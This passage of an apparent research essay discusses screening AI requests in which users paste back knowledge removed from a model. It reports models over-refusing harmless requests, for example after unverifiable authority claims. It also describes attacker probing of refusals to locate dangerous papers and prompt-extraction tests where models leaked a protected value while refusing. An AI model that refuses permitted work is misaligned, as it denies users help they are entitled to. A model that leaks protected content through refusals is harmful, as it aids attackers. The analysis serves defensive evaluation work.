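*Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* notes that more false alarms may be acceptable when an alarm prompts a callback before a large bank transfer than when it blocks routine calls. By the same reasoning, a provider can ask for verification on weaker evidence than it would need to refuse. Wybitul's graduated responses also depend on the strength of the evidence. Inviting users to explain themselves in the chat, rather than verifying them, can backfire. In *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Object More* (2026), four small open-weight models refused harmless requests more often when the user began by claiming an authority that the model couldn't verify.

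Having people review every request flagged for its content would take too long. At ten minutes each, the 50,095 flagged requests, 95 of them malicious, would take about 8,300 hours. Reviewing only those whose conversation also looks suspicious would take about 260 hours. Reviewers read the same text as the screener and can't tell a copied message from the original, so review helps most when the screener has misunderstood the science.

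Postponing the decision is another way to gather evidence. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* analyses "waiting-time" policies for network security, where responding to every alarm is expensive and ignoring alarms makes the detector useless. Waiting works when a user's next few messages will reveal more, but not when the user needs only a single reply.

### Judging the answer instead of the user

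OpenAI trains its models to give partial answers in a way that relies less on guessing intent. In older training, a model learned to comply or refuse based on what the request seemed to be for. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) shows a weakness of the older approach. OpenAI's o3 model fully answered a neutrally worded technical question about fireworks but refused a suspicious-sounding version that asked for the same information.

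Their alternative, safe-completion training, has two stages. First, a model receives a request along with OpenAI's written policy on the subject and chooses among a direct answer, general guidance without working details, and a refusal that offers alternatives. A second model discards the unsafe answers. The researchers then train the model on the remaining examples without the policy text, so it learns to apply the policy from memory.

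The second stage is reinforcement learning. Two graders score each reply for safety and helpfulness, both from 0 to 1, and the model's reward is the product of the two scores, much like the utility measure in OpenSafeIntent. A bare refusal therefore earns little, but a reply that explains a refusal well or suggests something safer also counts as helpful, which encourages the model to offer what help it can. The policy's test is whether a reply would materially lower the barrier to harm. However, if a user openly states a harmful aim, the model should refuse even if the information would normally be allowed.

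Yuan and colleagues tested this on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. They trained two versions of a model that differed only in the method of safety training. The safe-completion version was safer on dual-use prompts, about as safe on the others, and more helpful when its replies were safe. People who compared the two versions on 2,000 prompts rated 90% of the safe-completion version's replies safe, against 87% for the version trained to refuse. They found the safe-completion version more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

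The gap was larger between released models. GPT-5 Thinking, which had the new training, gave safe replies to dual-use prompts 9 percentage points more often than o3. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, 14.7% of its unsafe replies could have done moderate or serious harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. But GPT-5 Thinking differs from o3 in many other ways. In the controlled comparison on the biology prompts, the new training made the model about half a point more helpful on a four-point scale but did not make it safer.

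This approach is attractive when two people send identical messages, because the provider only has to find a reply acceptable to send to both. Reintroduction makes such a reply harder to find. General guidance may be harmless when sent to someone starting from nothing but useful to someone who has pasted in all but one step. Uppaal and colleagues found that 58% of high-level replies to dual-use prompts were unsafe, compared with 19% of replies that turned the request into a safer task and answered that concretely. A grader for reintroduction should probably score a reply by what it adds to the prompt. By that standard, a short correction to the user's own passage may add far more than a plain summary of it.

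### How people react

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, measured how users feel about the different responses. They gave 480 people in the United States a series of requests and asked them to imagine having a particular motive for each. For example, someone asking for classic jokes might be compiling a light-hearted book or looking for material to offend people with. Participants then read a prepared reply to each request and rated it, giving 3,840 ratings in total. The reply was a full answer, a partial one, a bare refusal, a refusal with reasons, or an offer of something related.

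People liked full answers best. Partial answers came next, with less than half the negative effect of a bare refusal. Whether the imagined motive was innocent or malicious made almost no difference by itself. People's reactions depended most on whether the reply matched what they expected.

The nine language models that Zheng and colleagues examined seldom gave partial answers, and the reward models developers use to train such systems often ranked partial answers lowest. The nine models predate GPT-5, so this may have changed where developers have adopted something like safe completions.

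The researchers required a partial answer to seem cooperative while being deliberately vague, and it couldn't say that it was leaving anything out. Some participants may therefore have preferred it because they didn't notice that they had received less than they asked for. That matters little with jokes, but a laboratory worker could act on incomplete instructions. The participants were also role-playing, saw only single replies, and didn't need the answers for their work. A provider can conclude from the study that people respond better to some real help than to none, but it should still tell a researcher that her answer is incomplete.

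### What a refusal gives away

Telling users that something is missing can also help an attacker. Shumailov and colleagues warn that when a model refuses to explain how to make a given chemical, a malicious user may learn from the refusal which recipes are worth pursuing. Reintroduction makes this worse because the user chooses the passages. Someone who has 200 papers and doesn't know which ones matter could submit each one and note which the provider refuses.

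In this situation, an accurate screener reveals more to an attacker than a crude one. If it refuses only one paper out of 200, the refusal identifies the paper the attacker was looking for. If it refuses 100 of them, he learns very little, but many legitimate readers lose the model's help. A provider could limit the leak by restricting how many such passages an unverified account can submit, or by asking for verification whenever a passage falls within a broad subject, so that the request doesn't single out the dangerous paper.

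The wording of a refusal can leak information too. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) describes a test in which attackers tried to extract a protected value from models' prompts. The value appeared in 52 of 895 final answers, and 27 of those quoted it while refusing to reveal it. Similarly, a model that refuses to fix the third step of a procedure "because the temperature is wrong" has revealed the error.

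*FORK* (2026) describes how a provider can improve its refusal messages over repeated rounds of attacks. After each round, a model reviews the guardrail's messages and identifies which facts helped legitimate users recover from a refusal and which were unnecessary or exploitable. For a pasted passage, a message could name the general subject and the verification that would give access, but it shouldn't point to the sentence that triggered the refusal.

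### A test for reintroduction

None of these choices can be based on measurements until someone tests screening on prompts that supply removed knowledge. The test could use a harmless subject, such as the harpsichord tuning described earlier. The testers would train a model on data that excludes the subject and tell the screener that the subject is restricted. They would then pair one passage from a tuning manual with several tasks and two kinds of user: those whom an outside record confirms as members of a tuners' guild, and those whom it doesn't.

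| Task with the same passage | Unverified user | Verified user |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise it for a concert programme | Answer | Answer |
| Work out an interval missing from the table | Answer in part or ask for verification | Answer |
| The same, to ruin a rival's instrument before a concert | Refuse | Refuse |

Each combination would appear once as a single message and once spread over several turns. Some malicious users should also hide their purpose and send the second request word for word. Others should use a verified account, as an insider or thief would. Comparing these cases would show how much each kind of evidence contributes. If every screener ran on the same requests, the testers could also measure how much the signals overlap instead of assuming they are independent.

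The testers would need to know whether a model had declined a task or failed at it. *Lumen-bench* (2026) addresses this by pairing each harmful request with a similar harmless one. Claude Haiku 4.5 did nothing harmful in that test, but it completed only 61 of the 110 harmless requests, so it may have been unable to carry out some of the harmful ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed all 110 harmless requests and did nothing harmful in the paired ones. A filtered model is especially likely to fail because it doesn't understand the task, so the testers should also run an unfiltered model, and run both models without the passage.

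To be reasonably confident that the false-alarm rate is below 0.05%, testers would need about 6,000 harmless cases with no false alarms among them. *SITO* (2026), an evaluation of a commercial safety filter, found no false alarms in three categories, but with only 115 to 118 harmless cases in each, the true rate could still have been as high as 3.2%. Testers should also report how many alarms would be correct at several assumed rates of misuse, since nobody knows the real one.

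No published benchmark appears to cover all of this. Chu and colleagues come closest to covering supplied passages, but they paired harmful texts only with harmless tasks and didn't vary who the user was. OpenSafeIntent varies the purpose of a task, but only in single messages. *RefusalBench* (2026) builds legitimate and unacceptable biology prompts from the same database records, a good way to hold the subject constant, but it doesn't test passages that a user supplies.

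Researchers who give removed knowledge back to a model have measured only what the model can then do. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) varies how much text and how many worked examples an unlearned model gets before each question. *Forget to Know, Remember to Use* puts the forgotten fact in the prompt and counts the model's use of it as a success. A screening test could reuse these materials, but it would have to add users for whom the model should not use the fact.
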